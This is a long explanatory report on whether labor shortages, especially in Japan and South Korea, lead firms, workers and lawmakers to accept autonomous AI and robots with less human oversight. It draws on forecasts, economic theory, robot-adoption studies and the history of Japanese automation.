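# Labor shortages, labor surpluses and the acceptance of AI autonomy

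## What is the claim, and what would count as evidence for it?

Many officials, executives and investors expect countries short of workers, above all Japan and South Korea, to let AI systems and robots act on their own sooner, and with less human supervision, than countries with workers to spare. They reason that if nobody applies for a job, a machine that does it takes nobody's wage, so firms want the machine, workers and voters don't object, and lawmakers see little reason to block it. The question also matters outside East Asia. The United Nations (2024) reported that one person in four already lives in a country whose population has peaked. The same projections have China's population falling from 1.4 billion in 2024 to 633 million in 2100, according to AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak* (2024).

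### Who makes the claim

The Japanese government makes the claim most openly. Its Cabinet Office wrote in *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) that "precisely because" Japan faces problems such as labor shortages, it can expect large benefits from agentic AI, meaning AI that pursues a goal by making a plan, carrying it out, checking the result and revising the plan. The office wants such systems used in fields including medical care, long-term care, policing, logistics and public transport, and it wants the country to redesign its regulations and institutions to suit them.

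Companies use the same argument for their products. Hitachi's chief executive, Toshiaki Tokunaga, cited a coming shortage of 11 million workers when he promised "autonomously evolving digital infrastructure", according to News On Japan's *Hitachi Turns to AI to Ease Labor Shortages*. The telecommunications company KDDI gave the shortage as its reason for planning more than 1,000 autonomous robots in shops, warehouses and factories by fiscal 2030, according to the same outlet's *KDDI Plans 1,000 AI Robots to Tackle Labor Shortages by 2030*.

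Investors make the social part of the argument. Larry Fink, who runs the asset manager BlackRock, told a World Economic Forum panel in April 2024 that the social problems of replacing people with machines would be "far easier" in countries with declining populations (quoted in The Sociable). *'No one's raising their hand'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Ally Warson, a partner at the venture firm UP.Partners, as saying that "no one wants to do these jobs".

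None of these people quite says that anyone will supervise the machines less. KDDI is talking about filling posts, and Fink about avoiding a fight over jobs. It is an inference that people who need machines will leave them unwatched, and this is the main doubt about the claim, because people can want machines without trusting them to act alone. A hospital with too few radiologists may be desperate for software that reads scans and still insist that a doctor sign every report. The Cabinet Office makes the case for speed, but in the same plan it wants people to use agentic AI "while retaining responsibility for decision-making".

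Researchers in Japan have voiced versions of this doubt for years. The preface to *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence/Robotics and Work/Employment* repeats the common view that the Japanese are more optimistic than others about AI and robots at work, but warns that machines will not immediately take over the Japanese workplace. A later study, *人口減少社会における自動化技術と仕事との関係* (2024), spent three years following companies that develop or use AI, focusing on short-staffed workplaces. The researchers found that exhausted workers got relief and that fewer skills were lost with the people who held them. But firms had brought in the machines before anyone had settled how far to trust them, and the researchers found too little research and debate about ethics and about how the tools affected people's sense of purpose at work.

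### Measuring shortage and surplus

A labor shortage exists when employers cannot fill jobs at the going wage. An employer who could fill a post by paying more still has a shortage in this sense, but could raise the wage instead of using a robot. Shortages can be cyclical or come from a shrinking population. A labor surplus exists when more people seek work, or better work, than there are jobs for. It includes underemployed people, who work fewer hours than they want or in jobs well below their training.

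The working-age population is the number of people aged 15 to 64, and the old-age dependency ratio is the number of people aged 65 and over per 100 people of working age. Japan's ratio is about 51 and rising steeply. Germany's is lower, and those of South Korea, the United States and China are lower still. India and Nigeria have young populations and the lowest ratios of the seven countries. The figures below for Japan come from Recruit Works Institute's *Future Predictions 2040 in Japan*, which drew them from the 2020 census and official projections made in 2017. The ratios are calculated from the two columns before them.

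| Year | Aged 15–64 (millions) | Aged 65+ (millions) | Old-age dependency ratio | Projected labor shortage (millions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | 77.4 | 33.8 | 44 | – |
| 2020 | 75.1 | 36.0 | 48 | – |
| 2025 | 71.7 | 36.8 | 51 | 0.6 |
| 2030 | 68.8 | 37.2 | 54 | 3.4 |
| 2035 | 64.9 | 37.8 | 58 | 6.8 |
| 2040 | 59.8 | 39.2 | 66 | 11.0 |

Other measures describe the market. The one most used in Japan is the number of job openings per applicant at public employment offices. In October 2025 the labor ministry, MHLW (2025), counted 1,366,131 openings and 1,152,570 applicants for work other than part-time, or 1.19 openings per applicant. The ministry also divides the number of people who found work through the offices by the number of new openings. For the same kind of work that month, the result was 9.3%, so employers filled fewer than one new opening in ten this way. Both measures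 leave out hiring through private agencies or company websites.

Unemployment, the most familiar measure of surplus labor, is misleading for comparing rich countries with poor ones. Most workers in India and Nigeria have no unemployment insurance, so those who cannot find a good job take a bad one. A modest unemployment rate can therefore hide a very large surplus of workers.

A shrinking population and a tight labor market are different things, as Japan shows. The OECD found that the number of people in work there rose by 9% over 15 years, though total hours worked fell by 6% between 2007 and 2022 because so many of the new workers were part-time. According to the Japan Economic Foundation, women and people over 65 filled many of the gaps that working-age men left in construction and manufacturing. The market has loosened more recently. In JILPT's *Job openings-to-applicants ratio*, a series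 from Japan's national institute for labor research, the yearly average of openings per applicant, including part-time jobs, fell from 1.31 in 2023 to 1.22 in 2025, and the monthly figure was 1.18 in January 2026. *Japan Job Availability Down for 3rd Year in FY 2025* (Jiji Press, 2026) attributes the decline to soaring prices, higher minimum wages and firms' own labor-saving efforts. That last cause makes the ratio harder to use as a predictor of automation, because automation also pushes the ratio down.

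Population ageing limits unemployment. When few people are entering the labor force, a hiring slowdown leaves fewer people without jobs, as the World Economic Forum argued in *AI will transform work. Demographics will define the labour market* (2026). So unemployment can be low even when employers aren't eager to hire.

### The missing 11 million

The number that Tokunaga cited comes from the Recruit Works Institute, the research arm of a large Japanese recruitment company. Its researchers built a simulation in three parts. The first estimated the demand for labor in each industry from output, wages and working hours. The second estimated supply by multiplying the official population projection by the share of each sex and age group likely to work. For instance, the researchers expected 83.5% of married women aged 30 to 34 to be in the labor force in 2040, up from 71.5% in 2021. In the third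 part, the ratio of job openings to applicants changed wages and unemployment, which in turn changed supply and demand. The simulation projected a demand for 68.7 million workers in 2040 and a supply of 57.7 million.

The simulation starts from a gap of zero in 2022, when the employment offices had 1.28 openings per applicant, so its "shortage" is not what that ratio measures. Of the 11 million, about 8.2 million come from the fall in supply after 2022 and 2.8 million from a rise in demand, much of it for elder care. The researchers assumed little economic growth; more growth would widen the gap. They also kept the 2020 mix of occupations within each industry through 2040, which leaves almost no room for AI to change what jobs exist. The 11 million is best read as an estimate of the gap if nobody acts to reduce it.

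Other forecasters get quite different answers. Chuo University and the consultancy Persol expect a shortage equal to 3.84 million workers in 2035, even as the number of people in work rises (Chuo University's *Releasing the “Labor Market Future Forecasts 2035* (2024)). Recruit Works forecasts a shortage of 6.8 million for the same year. The economy ministry expects no large overall shortage in 2040, provided that investment and the use of AI go to plan (METI's *2040年の就業構造推計（改訂版）と人材需給ミスマッチを踏まえた取組について* (2026)). Its forecast already assumes that AI, robots and better-trained workers will do the work of about 2 million people.

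METI expects a mismatch between workers and jobs in 2040. It projects 4.4 million more clerical workers than clerical jobs and a surplus of about 0.8 million graduates in the humanities and social sciences. It also projects shortages of 2.6 million workers in factories, construction and services and 3.4 million people able to put AI and robots to use. Greater Tokyo would have too many workers, while Hokkaido and the northeast would have too few. If generative AI advances faster than in the main estimate, demand for clerical workers would fall from 10.4 million to 6.8 million. Recruit Works expects Japan to lack a quarter of the care workers it needs, so the country could be short of both carers and good jobs for graduates.

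South Korea has a similar split. The Korea Times reported that the country's state employment institute expects the heaviest job losses between 2024 and 2034 in routine work that is easy to automate, with sales jobs down by 268,000. Yet the country also has unused labor. If Koreans joined the labor force at Japanese rates, 1.22 million more people would be in work, according to Asia Business Daily's *Jobs to Drop Sharply From 2030*. Anyone who claims that scarcity makes "Japan" or "South Korea" accept AI has to specify which workers are scarce, because a care home manager and an unemployed graduate face different labor markets.

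### Acting alone, and who is watching

AI autonomy is the extent to which an AI system or robot decides and acts without a person approving each step. Human oversight is a person's duty and practical ability to watch, correct or stop it. For example, a woman might use an AI assistant to reorder her father's heart medicine. At the lowest level of autonomy, the assistant prepares the order and waits for her approval. At a higher level, it places the order and notifies her, and she has a day to cancel. At the highest level, it places the order, switches to a cheaper brand if the usual one is out of stock, and contacts nobody.

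The middle case is the hardest to classify. She still has the duty to check, so her oversight is formally intact, but if she gets forty notices a day, she has lost most of her ability to do so.

The Cabinet Office lists three arrangements that Japanese officials are discussing. "Human in the loop" means that people take part directly while the AI carries out the task, which fits the assistant that waits. "Human on the loop" means that people design and monitor the process and let the AI carry it out, which fits the assistant that sends notices. "Human in the lead" means that people treat AI as a tool and keep the initiative in decisions. This third arrangement concerns who sets the goals, and it could be combined with either of the other two. None of the three fits the assistant that contacts nobody.

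Medicine is also a consequential task, meaning one in which an error can make someone lose their health, safety, freedom, job or a large sum of money. A system that decides which patient gets a bed is a proper test of the claim, while a robot that roams a warehouse at night is not, even though the two may be equally autonomous.

### Four links, and how each could fail

"Acceptance" can mean at least four things: adoption by firms, consent of workers, approval in surveys and permission in law. The claim combines them into one sequence that leads from labor scarcity to weaker oversight of AI, and each step needs its own evidence.

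Adoption by firms is the easiest to check. If the claim is right, firms and regions that are shorter of workers should automate more than others of similar wealth in similar industries. The claim would fail if they cut services, moved abroad or hired immigrants instead. Firms' stated motives are weaker evidence than their actions. The Japanese three-year study distinguished labor shortage, efficiency and imitation of other organizations as reasons for using AI, and labor shortage is the most respectable of the three to give in public. Adoption is also weak evidence of autonomy, since a firm can automate with a robot arm that only repeats one fixed movement.

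Workers' consent, or lack of it, can be seen in strikes, bargaining and refusals to use a system. *Managing Japan's Shrinking Labor Force With AI and Robots* (Schneider, Hong and Le, 2018), by economists at the International Monetary Fund, gives a reason to expect consent when labor is scarce. Their simulations for the G20 countries pointed to a falling share of income for labor and rising inequality, but in the same simulations for Japan alone, where the workforce is shrinking, even machines that fully replaced workers could raise wages. They also warned that women in temporary and part-time jobs were especially exposed. If scarcity makes workers more accepting, resistance should fall when labor is scarce and return when the shortage eases. The opposite is also plausible, because workers who are hard to replace have more power to refuse.

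If shortages affect public opinion, people in short-staffed places should be more willing to hand over consequential tasks without a person checking. A general liking for robots is not enough. The cleanest test is a survey experiment in which researchers tell a randomly chosen group about a shortage and compare its answers with those of a group told nothing. It would count heavily against a link between shortages and acceptance if the two groups gave the same answers, or if they differed on tasks like carrying boxes but not on tasks like choosing a medical treatment.

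Legal permission is the link in the claim that concerns human oversight. The claim would be supported if ageing countries dropped the requirement for a human supervisor earlier than others, did so in the occupations where workers are scarcest, and had lawmakers who gave scarcity as the reason. Evidence against it would be ageing countries subsidizing robots while keeping a responsible person in charge, or young countries deregulating first. Supervision can also weaken without a change in the law, if one employee ends up watching thirty machines. The links need not occur in order, since a government can permit a system that most voters dislike.

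### What else could explain the pattern

If Japan does turn out to give machines more freedom than Nigeria, that would prove little about the effect of labor shortages, because the two countries differ in many other ways. This subject has several confounders, which are third factors that can create or hide a link between two others.

Income is the most obvious alternative explanation, because ageing countries are mostly rich and robots are expensive. Fink compares shrinking developed countries with growing developing ones that have little education, so the comparison mixes demography with wealth and schooling. Economic growth is another possible explanation, because people who have seen technology make them better off may welcome more of it whatever their country's birth rate. Trust in government may matter more than either, because people who believe that officials have inspected a driverless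 bus have less need for a driver.

Immigration policy is part of the cause in some versions of the argument. Schneider and colleagues traced Japan's incentive to automate to a shrinking workforce combined with low immigration. A country with a shrinking workforce but higher immigration might never face the same pressure, and Japan may be becoming such a country. The Japan Times (2024) reported that Japan is on course to have 5.91 million foreign workers in 2040, though a state-backed research institute thinks it will need almost a million more to meet its growth target. Union structure affects workers' consent directly. A union that organizes a single company, whose members expect to be retrained and kept on, has less to fear from a robot than a union that defends one trade across many employers.

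Governments also have robot industries to promote. Gioino noted that Japan's economy ministry hopes for 30% of the world market in AI-driven robots and machines by 2040. *Japan Targets 10 Million AI Robots by 2040* (Ticong, 2026) described a national target of 10 million AI robots. Officials with such plans would have good reason to talk about labor shortages even if the shortages were mild.

Comparisons within one country avoid many of these problems. Japan's prefectures share the same national laws, but Recruit Works expects all except Tokyo to be short of workers by 2040, with gaps of over 30% in places such as Niigata and Ehime. Changes over time offer another test, because Japan kept ageing between 2023 and early 2026 while its labor market loosened. Consent and approval should have fallen slightly in those years if a tight labor market makes people accept machines that act alone, but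 held steady or grown if ageing itself does.

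## Does a shortage of workers make firms automate?

Economists have argued for almost a century that when labor becomes expensive, people invent and buy machines that save it. John Hicks wrote in 1932 that changing prices encourage invention "directed to economizing the use of a factor which has become relatively expensive", where a factor is any input to production, such as labor or land. In 1962 the historian H. J. Habakkuk used the same idea to argue that American manufacturers mechanized faster than British ones in the nineteenth century because American workers were scarcer and cost more. In the modern version, called the theory of directed technical change, the relative scarcity of labor, capital or skills affects which technologies people invent and adopt. The theory is about the choices of firms and inventors, and does not cover what workers, voters and lawmakers will accept.

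If the theory is right, a surplus of labor should slow the adoption of machines, and historians have found cases of this. Acemoglu (2010), in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, cites Robert Allen's work on the spinning jenny, which spread quickly in high-wage Britain but slowly in France and India, where it saved less money. He also cites a study of a sophisticated wheel for spinning hemp in fourteenth-century China. Later generations abandoned it and never adapted it for cotton, largely because labor was cheap.

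### When scarcity speeds up technology and when it slows it down

Scarce labor makes labor-saving machines more attractive, but it also leaves fewer workers to use any new technology and reduces the earnings of the firms that might pay for it. In most models of economic growth, these drawbacks outweigh that attraction, and labor scarcity slows technological progress.

Acemoglu worked out which effect wins. Let output G depend on the amount of labor L, on other inputs, and on the level of technology θ, which costs C(θ) to develop. The supplier of the technology chooses θ to make G − C as large as possible, so it stops at the point where a little more technology would add exactly as much output as it costs. Now suppose that L falls. Everything depends on whether a little more technology has become worth more or less than before:

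dθ/dL = (∂²G/∂L∂θ) ÷ (C″ − ∂²G/∂θ²)

The denominator is positive under his assumptions, so the fraction has the same sign as its numerator, which is the effect of better technology on labor's marginal product (the extra output from one more worker). Fewer workers therefore lead to more technology if better technology lowers labor's marginal product, and to less technology if it raises it.

*Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change* (San, 2021) compares a tomato harvester with a fertilizer. The harvester lets a farmer pick the same crop with fewer people, so an additional picker is worth less once the farmer has a harvester. Fertilizer gives pickers more to pick, so it makes an additional picker worth more. A shortage of pickers should therefore encourage people to invent harvesters and discourage them from inventing fertilizers.

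So "scarcity drives technology" is not a general law. Acemoglu thought that it may have held for the machines of the Industrial Revolution and may not hold in rich countries today. One reason for doubt is that wages have risen for two centuries alongside technology, which is easier to explain if technology mostly makes workers more valuable. (He showed that labor-saving technology can also be consistent with rising wages in the long run.)

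He also pointed out that in a fully competitive economy, firms already use the technology that suits the prices they face. If a shortage then pushes them towards machines, they are adapting to a loss, and the same machines would have lowered net output when workers were plentiful. Scarcity leads to real progress only if something else is present, such as knowledge that spills over between firms or a supplier with market power.

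### The firm's comparison

A single firm faces a simpler decision. It compares the cost of an hour of a person's work with the cost of having a machine do the same work.

Suppose a factory is considering buying a robot arm. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Demographics and Automation*, put the price of an industrial robot at $50,000 to $120,000 and its average life at about 12 years. The other numbers here are invented. The arm costs $100,000, plus $140,000 to install and program, which comes to $20,000 a year over 12 years. Repairs, electricity and interest add $16,000 a year. If the factory runs one shift of 2,000 hours a year, the robot costs $18 an hour.

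If a robot costs a firm $18 an hour and a worker who does the same job costs $16, the firm doesn't buy the robot. Then a shortage raises the cost of the worker to $20, while the robot's cost and abilities stay the same. The robot now saves $2 an hour, or $4,000 over a 2,000-hour year, so the firm buys it.

If the worker does 25% more work in an hour than the robot, the firm has to divide her $20 wage by 1.25. She then effectively costs $16, and the firm keeps her. In general, a firm automates a task when W/A is greater than P, where W is the wage, A is the worker's productivity relative to the machine and P is the hourly cost of the machine. This is the adoption rule in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model.

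Supervision adds to the cost of a robot. Suppose the robot and the worker are equally fast, as before, but someone has to watch the robots at the same $20 wage. With one supervisor for every four robots, each robot costs $23 an hour, and the firm is better off with workers. With one for every twenty, each robot costs $19, and the firm automates. A shortage raises the supervisor's wage as well as the worker's, so it gives the firm a reason both to buy robots and to watch them less. This incentive is the most direct way a labor shortage can weaken human oversight, though the law or the risk of an accident may outweigh it.

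### Ageing and industrial robots

Acemoglu and Restrepo made the most thorough attempt to test the theory on modern machines. In their model, middle-aged workers do production tasks, which take strength and dexterity, and older workers do support tasks. Machines can do some of the production tasks. As the population ages, production workers become scarce and their wages rise, so more firms find machines cheaper than workers. The higher wages also make it more profitable to invent new automation. If the model is right, the effect should be largest in industries that rely on middle-aged workers and in those where robots can do more of the work.

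The theory is therefore about a shortage of middle-aged workers in particular. In a 2018 draft, Acemoglu and Restrepo identified workers aged 36 to 55 as those whom robots replace in the United States. In the published article, they found that robots most harmed the jobs and wages of Americans aged roughly 35 to 54, with mild effects on those over 55 and none on those over 65. To measure ageing across countries, they used a wider band, dividing the number of people aged 56 and over by the number aged 21 to 55.

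The countries people usually cite fit the pattern. The table gives robot density as the number of industrial robots per 1,000 workers, though many industry figures are per 10,000 manufacturing employees. The draft and the article differ slightly, and the article's figures count workers in manufacturing, mining, construction and utilities.

| Country | Robots per 1,000 workers in 2014, draft of 2018 | Robots per 1,000 industrial workers in 2014, article of 2021 |
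| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 9.1 | 8.4 |
| Japan | 14.2 | 13.8 |
| Germany | 17.0 | 17.1 |
| South Korea | 20.1 | 19.7 |

Four countries are too few to prove much, so Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 60. They related each country's yearly increase in robots per 1,000 industrial workers between 1993 and 2014 to the expected change in its ratio of older to middle-aged people between 1990 and 2025. They looked ahead to 2025 because a firm that buys a robot expects to use it for years. They also adjusted for each country's region, income, population and schooling, and for how old its people were at the start.

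The coefficient on ageing was 0.73, with a standard error of 0.22. Over the period, Germany was projected to gain 51 older people per 100 middle-aged ones, and the United States 28. A difference of 20, roughly the gap between the two countries, goes with 0.15 more robots per 1,000 workers each year, or about three more over the two decades. This is a large effect, since the average increase across all the countries was also about three. It accounts for half the gap in robot adoption between Germany and the United States.

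Japan isn't in this comparison. The industry federation that collects the data counted some other machines in Japan as robots until 2000, so the Japanese figures aren't comparable over time. The evidence on Japan in the best-known study of ageing and robots therefore comes mainly from the country's exports and patents.

#### Is ageing really the cause?

Young people move to places with good jobs, and robots may change where those jobs are, so automation could itself affect how fast a place ages. To deal with this, Acemoglu and Restrepo used birth rates from 1950 to 1984 as an instrument, a source of variation in ageing that robots could not have caused. When they used only the part of ageing that those birth rates predict, the estimate rose slightly, to 0.78. The method still assumes that past birth rates affected automation only through the age of the population. That assumption could fail,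 because a country whose birth rate fell early might also differ in its schools or companies.

Several other checks reduce this worry. Ageing between 1950 and 1990 didn't predict robot adoption after 1993, whereas current and expected ageing did. The link also held, less precisely, in comparisons of each country with itself across two periods, which rule out fixed national habits or institutions as the explanation. Ageing countries imported more automatic welding machines and numerically controlled machine tools, but not more hand-operated tools, vending machines or laundry machines. If the cause were elderly customers demanding more automated goods and services, imports of vending machines should have risen too.

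Unions and labor taxes were also associated with more robots, presumably because they raise the cost of labor. We would expect this from the firm's comparison, but it means that a country can have expensive labor and many robots without a shortage of workers.

Countries buy robots when they run short of the particular people who do factory work. Once Acemoglu and Restrepo accounted for the balance between older and middle-aged people, robot adoption didn't depend on whether the population was growing or shrinking, or on the ratio of people over 65 to everyone younger. These results don't fit the popular claim that countries automate because they are running out of people in general.

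#### Two different percentages

Sources give different figures for the share of the variation in automation between countries that ageing explains. The figure is 35% in MIT News' *Study*, a press release about the article, and "close to a half" in the article's introduction, where it covers "robots and other automation technologies" together.

The 35% is the share of the differences in robot adoption that ageing explains when it is the only variable in the regression. Acemoglu and Restrepo never tie "close to a half" to a particular regression. It could refer to the 48% that ageing and world region explain together, or to the roughly 50% of the variation in robot exports that ageing explains alone. Ageing alone explains just over 20% of the variation in robot imports and 35% in robot patents. The 35% for adoption is the safer number for robot use, but it measures a correlation, some of which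 may reflect other things that ageing countries have in common.

The press release also attributes 80% of the gap in robot use between Germany and the United States to ageing. That figure matches a version of the regression that gives more weight to countries with large manufacturing sectors. In the main version, the figure is 50%.

#### Industries and American towns

Acemoglu and Restrepo compared the same industries across 58 countries, to rule out that some countries have more robots simply because they make more cars. They found that ageing countries installed more robots within each industry. As their theory implies, the effect was larger in industries that rely more on middle-aged workers. When the ratio of older to middle-aged people rose by 10 percentage points, yearly installations rose by 0.25 robots per 1,000 workers in chemicals, plastics and pharmaceuticals, which rely heavily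 on these workers, and by 0.05 in textiles, which rely on them much less.

The effect was also larger in industries where robots could do more of the work, such as metal products. Outside manufacturing, an employer such as a nursing home may be badly short of staff and still find no machine on the market that does the job.

Acemoglu and Restrepo had no count of robots within the United States, so they looked at the locations of integrators, firms that install, program and maintain robots, usually close to their customers. Across 722 local labor markets, a 10-point increase in ageing raised the chance of having an integrator by 6.45 percentage points, compared with an average of 20%. Since all these places are in one country, differences in national law or culture can't explain the pattern.

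This local result depends heavily on the birth-rate instrument. Without it, the estimate is less than a quarter as large and only marginally distinguishable from zero. There is good reason to prefer the larger estimate, since Americans move between towns much more readily than people move between countries. But the local result is weaker evidence than the international comparison.

#### Machines travel

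Ageing countries also develop machines and export them. A 20-point difference in ageing roughly doubled a country's robot exports relative to its other industrial exports. Firms around the world installed about 381,000 robots in 2017, and German and Japanese factories made over 80% of them.

So a country with plenty of workers can end up with machines designed for a country that is short of them. In slides from 2019, Acemoglu and Restrepo argued that this had happened to the United States. In their model, automation that a country develops because of its own ageing never lowers wages there, but automation that arrives from abroad can. They contrasted the harm that robots did to American workers with the situation in Germany, where a separate study found no such harm. If they are right, workers in ageing countries have less reason to fight robots over wages, though people can still object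 to a machine that doesn't cut their pay.

### When the workers suddenly left

Ageing is slow, and many other things change along with it, so sudden changes in the supply of workers are clearer tests. The best-studied of these changes took place on American farms.

From 1942 to 1964, the Bracero agreements between the United States and Mexico brought Mexican laborers to work on American farms for a season at a time. At the program's height in the mid-1950s, almost half a million came each year. President Kennedy believed that they held down the wages of American farm workers, and the Johnson administration ended the program on December 31, 1964.

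Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, tested whether wages then rose. They used government archives to work out how many braceros had worked in each state, then compared how wages changed after 1964 in states that had relied heavily on them and states that hadn't. In six states, including California and Texas, braceros had made up more than a fifth of hired seasonal workers.

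Clemens and colleagues first calculated how much losing the braceros should have raised wages. In a state where braceros were 30% of the seasonal workforce, wages should have risen by about 12% if farmers changed nothing else. If farmers could buy more of the equipment they already used, the rise should have been about 3%. If they could also switch to different technology or different crops, wages need not have risen at all. The data ruled out the rise predicted for farmers who didn't adapt, and were consistent with no effect on wages or employment. They concluded that farmers had adapted by using technology that needed less labor and by changing their mix of crops.

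A shortage can bring in machines without raising wages, even though in the factory example the higher wage was the whole reason for buying the robot. This happened on the farms because farmers were using old and new methods side by side. When workers left, farmers switched more of the land to machine harvesting. The remaining hand-picked land had about as many workers per acre as before, so an additional worker there added as much value as before and earned the same wage. A firm that is close to automating needs only a small incentive to do it. Flat wages in a country like Japan therefore don't show that its shortages are imaginary, or that they have no effect on automation.

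The change in crops is just as important, because it is one way a shortage can fail to lead to automation. Where no machine could do the picking, a farmer could grow something else. Similarly, a city bus company that can't find drivers can cut a route.

San studied invention rather than adoption. He searched the text of American patents for the names of 16 crops and counted the harvesting and mowing patents for each, finding a total of 2,563 between 1948 and 1985. Foreign workers had supplied from 2% of seasonal labor in tobacco to 55% in lettuce. He then compared how patenting changed after 1964 for crops that had lost many workers and crops that had lost few.

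After the program ended, a crop had 3.3% more patents a year for each additional percentage point of foreign labor it had used before. A crop with one standard deviation more foreign labor (about 16 points) had 71% more patents, or almost three extra a year on top of an average of four. The effect was smaller, at 2.3% per point, when patents were weighted by how often later patents cited them. The effect was stronger for the tasks that took the most labor, as the theory of labor-saving invention predicts.

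Patents rose almost immediately and peaked after three or four years, which suggests that some inventors already had machines that were nearly ready and needed only a market. But the effect lasted for at least 15 years, so the shortage must also have led to new inventions. The sample of sixteen crops is small, but San found similar effects when he added other crops. He found somewhat larger effects when he predicted each crop's use of foreign labor from how far from the Mexican border it was grown and the size of the local Mexican population.

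In the states that had used braceros, farm values fell more in the counties that lost more workers, even with the new machines. This fits Acemoglu's point that firms can adopt machines as a second-best option.

Evidence from other times and places also suggests that scarce labor encourages automation. Clemens and colleagues cite research by Richard Hornbeck and Suresh Naidu, who found that farming advanced technically after the Mississippi flood of 1927 because many people moved to other states and left labor scarce. Acemoglu and Restrepo cite two studies on abundant labor. One found that stagnant wages slowed the spread of tractors before 1940. In the other, Ethan Lewis found that metalworking and equipment plants adopted less automation in American cities that received more low-skilled immigrants during the 1980s, which matters for a country like Japan that is starting to admit more foreign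 workers.

This is good evidence that scarce labor makes firms automate physical work. It comes from countries, industries, towns, farms and patents, and most of it points the same way. But economists have been counting machines and patents, which doesn't show whether workers accepted the machines. A lettuce grower who bought a harvester in 1966, for example, did not need the pickers' approval, and most of them had already gone home to Mexico.

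### From robots to AI

It's much less clear that the same thing will happen with AI. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, ageing makes manual workers scarce, and industrial robots can do manual work such as welding. AI systems that approve loans or read scans replace workers who exercise judgment, and ageing doesn't make those workers scarce in the model.

Acemoglu and Restrepo's model might imply that ageing weakens the case for automating office work. In the model, ageing raises production workers' wages and lowers support workers' wages, because older workers move into support tasks and increase the supply of labor there. Acemoglu and Restrepo didn't let machines do support tasks, but if wages affected automation there in the same way, lower pay would give firms less reason to automate. Japan's economy ministry forecasts a similar pattern for 2040, with too many clerks and too few factory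 workers.

The little data on office technology doesn't contradict this. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that ageing countries neither imported more computers nor took out relatively more patents on them. They wrote that AI could automate a wider set of tasks, and left that for future research. Their robot data end in 2014, well before firms could buy an AI agent, so the lack of an effect on computers is only a hint about agents. An agent in 2026 can often do a day of an office worker's work, while a computer in 2005 mostly helped her do it.

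Under Acemoglu's 2010 condition, whether a labor shortage encourages or discourages AI also depends on whether AI replaces workers or helps them. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) models an ageing economy in which firms own AI as a separate kind of capital. In the main version of the model, AI replaces people in some tasks but makes labor more productive overall, so better AI raises wages. Wages fall only if firms can substitute AI for labor much more easily than most estimates suggest. If the main version is right, AI is closer to the fertilizer than to the tomato harvester for the economy as a whole, and Acemoglu's condition implies that a general shortage of workers would discourage it. A shortage in a particular occupation could still encourage automation. For example, a trucking firm that can't hire drivers wants self-driving trucks, whatever AI does to the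 average wage.

In Yango's model, ageing can also lead to automation in a different way. People who expect to live longer save more for retirement, which adds to the supply of capital and pushes down interest rates. Cheaper borrowing makes any expensive machine more attractive, even without a shortage of workers, and would lower the $18 in the factory example.

Acemoglu and Restrepo doubted that cheap capital explained why ageing countries adopted more robots. Savings flow easily between rich countries, so Japanese savers can finance a factory in Ohio. Cheap capital also doesn't explain why ageing countries bought so much more of a few specific kinds of machine. It may matter more for AI, because data centers need so much capital. But Yango's paper is theoretical and has no data on which firms or countries adopt AI, so it can't show whether this is true.

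Finally, the effect of labor shortages on automation may limit itself. San pointed out that if scarce labor encourages labor-saving inventions, then AI that replaces workers will free some of them to look for other jobs. Labor becomes less scarce, wage pressure eases, and further automation saves firms less money. The size of this effect depends on whether the people who lose their jobs can do the ones that are short of staff. An insurance clerk in Tokyo who loses her job to AI does not relieve a shortage of welders in Niigata unless she moves there and learns to weld.

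## How did Japan and South Korea come to use so many robots, and is AI following the same path?

Japan's first factory robots arrived during a labor shortage. In 1967 the country's employment offices had about one opening for every applicant, and by 1973 they had 1.76. Villages had been sending teenagers to city factories for two decades and had fewer left to send, and more of those who remained were staying in school. Also in 1967, Joseph Engelberger, whose American company Unimation built the first industrial robots, lectured in Tokyo to a more attentive audience than he was used to at home. Kawasaki Heavy Industries licensed his design in 1968 and a year later produced the Kawasaki-Unimate, a hydraulic arm that carmakers used for spot welding.

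The timing of Japan's robot boom fits the theory less well. Few firms bought robots in the 1970s. The boom came after 1980, which the Japanese industry named "year one" of the robot era, and by the middle of the decade Japan had more than half of the world's industrial robots by most counts. By then the general labor shortage had been over for years. Openings per applicant fell to 0.61 in 1975, after the oil crisis, and the yearly average stayed below 1 until 1988.

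Factories had other reasons to buy robots in the 1980s. Electric motors and microprocessors had made robot arms more precise and much easier to reprogram, so the same robot could weld several models of car. The government offered tax breaks and cheap loans, and a new leasing company, partly financed by a state bank, rented robots to small firms. Japanese car production had also doubled, from 5.3 million in 1970 to 11 million in 1980. There was still a labor shortage, but it was mostly in jobs like welding and spray painting, which were hot, dirty and bad for the lungs, and small firms in particular struggled to fill them. Acemoglu and Restrepo similarly found decades later that firms adopt robots more in response to a shortage of particular kinds of workers than to a shortage of workers overall.

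The boom ended in the early 1990s, when share and land prices crashed. Companies cut investment, and many moved production to cheaper countries in Asia. The number of robots in Japan reached a little over 400,000 in the late 1990s but fell to under 300,000 by the mid-2010s. A stricter definition of "robot" may explain some of the fall around 2000, but the number was even lower in 2015.

Japan's working-age population peaked in 1995, and its stock of robots shrank in the same years that the population began to decline. A shrinking workforce was therefore not enough by itself to make factories add robots. Japan didn't have a labor shortage in the ordinary sense, since in 1999 there was less than one job opening for every two applicants. The number of robots recovered as the labor market tightened in the 2010s. By 2024 Japan had about 450,000 robots, only slightly more than in the 1990s. That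 estimate is inferred from the International Federation of Robotics' *Robot density surges in Europe, Asia and Americas*, which puts China's stock at around 2 million, about 4.5 times Japan's.

### Why Japanese firms bought robots and workers let them

Large Japanese firms rarely dismissed their regular workers, so replacing a welder with a robot saved wages only if the firm had other work for him. A growing firm could move him to another job and hire one person fewer the next spring. Lifetime employment also made retraining worthwhile, because a worker who stayed until retirement would repay the cost. This explanation accounts for both the spread of robots and the later slowdown, because when growth stopped in the 1990s, firms had nowhere to put the people whom robots would have replaced.

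Most Japanese unions represent workers at a single company, so a welder who became a robot technician kept his union, his seniority and usually his pay. In 1955 employers and some unions agreed on principles for raising productivity, under which companies would protect jobs, consult workers about changes and share the gains. Nissan and its union applied the same idea to robots in 1983, when the company promised to consult the union before introducing new technology and not to dismiss or demote anyone because of it.

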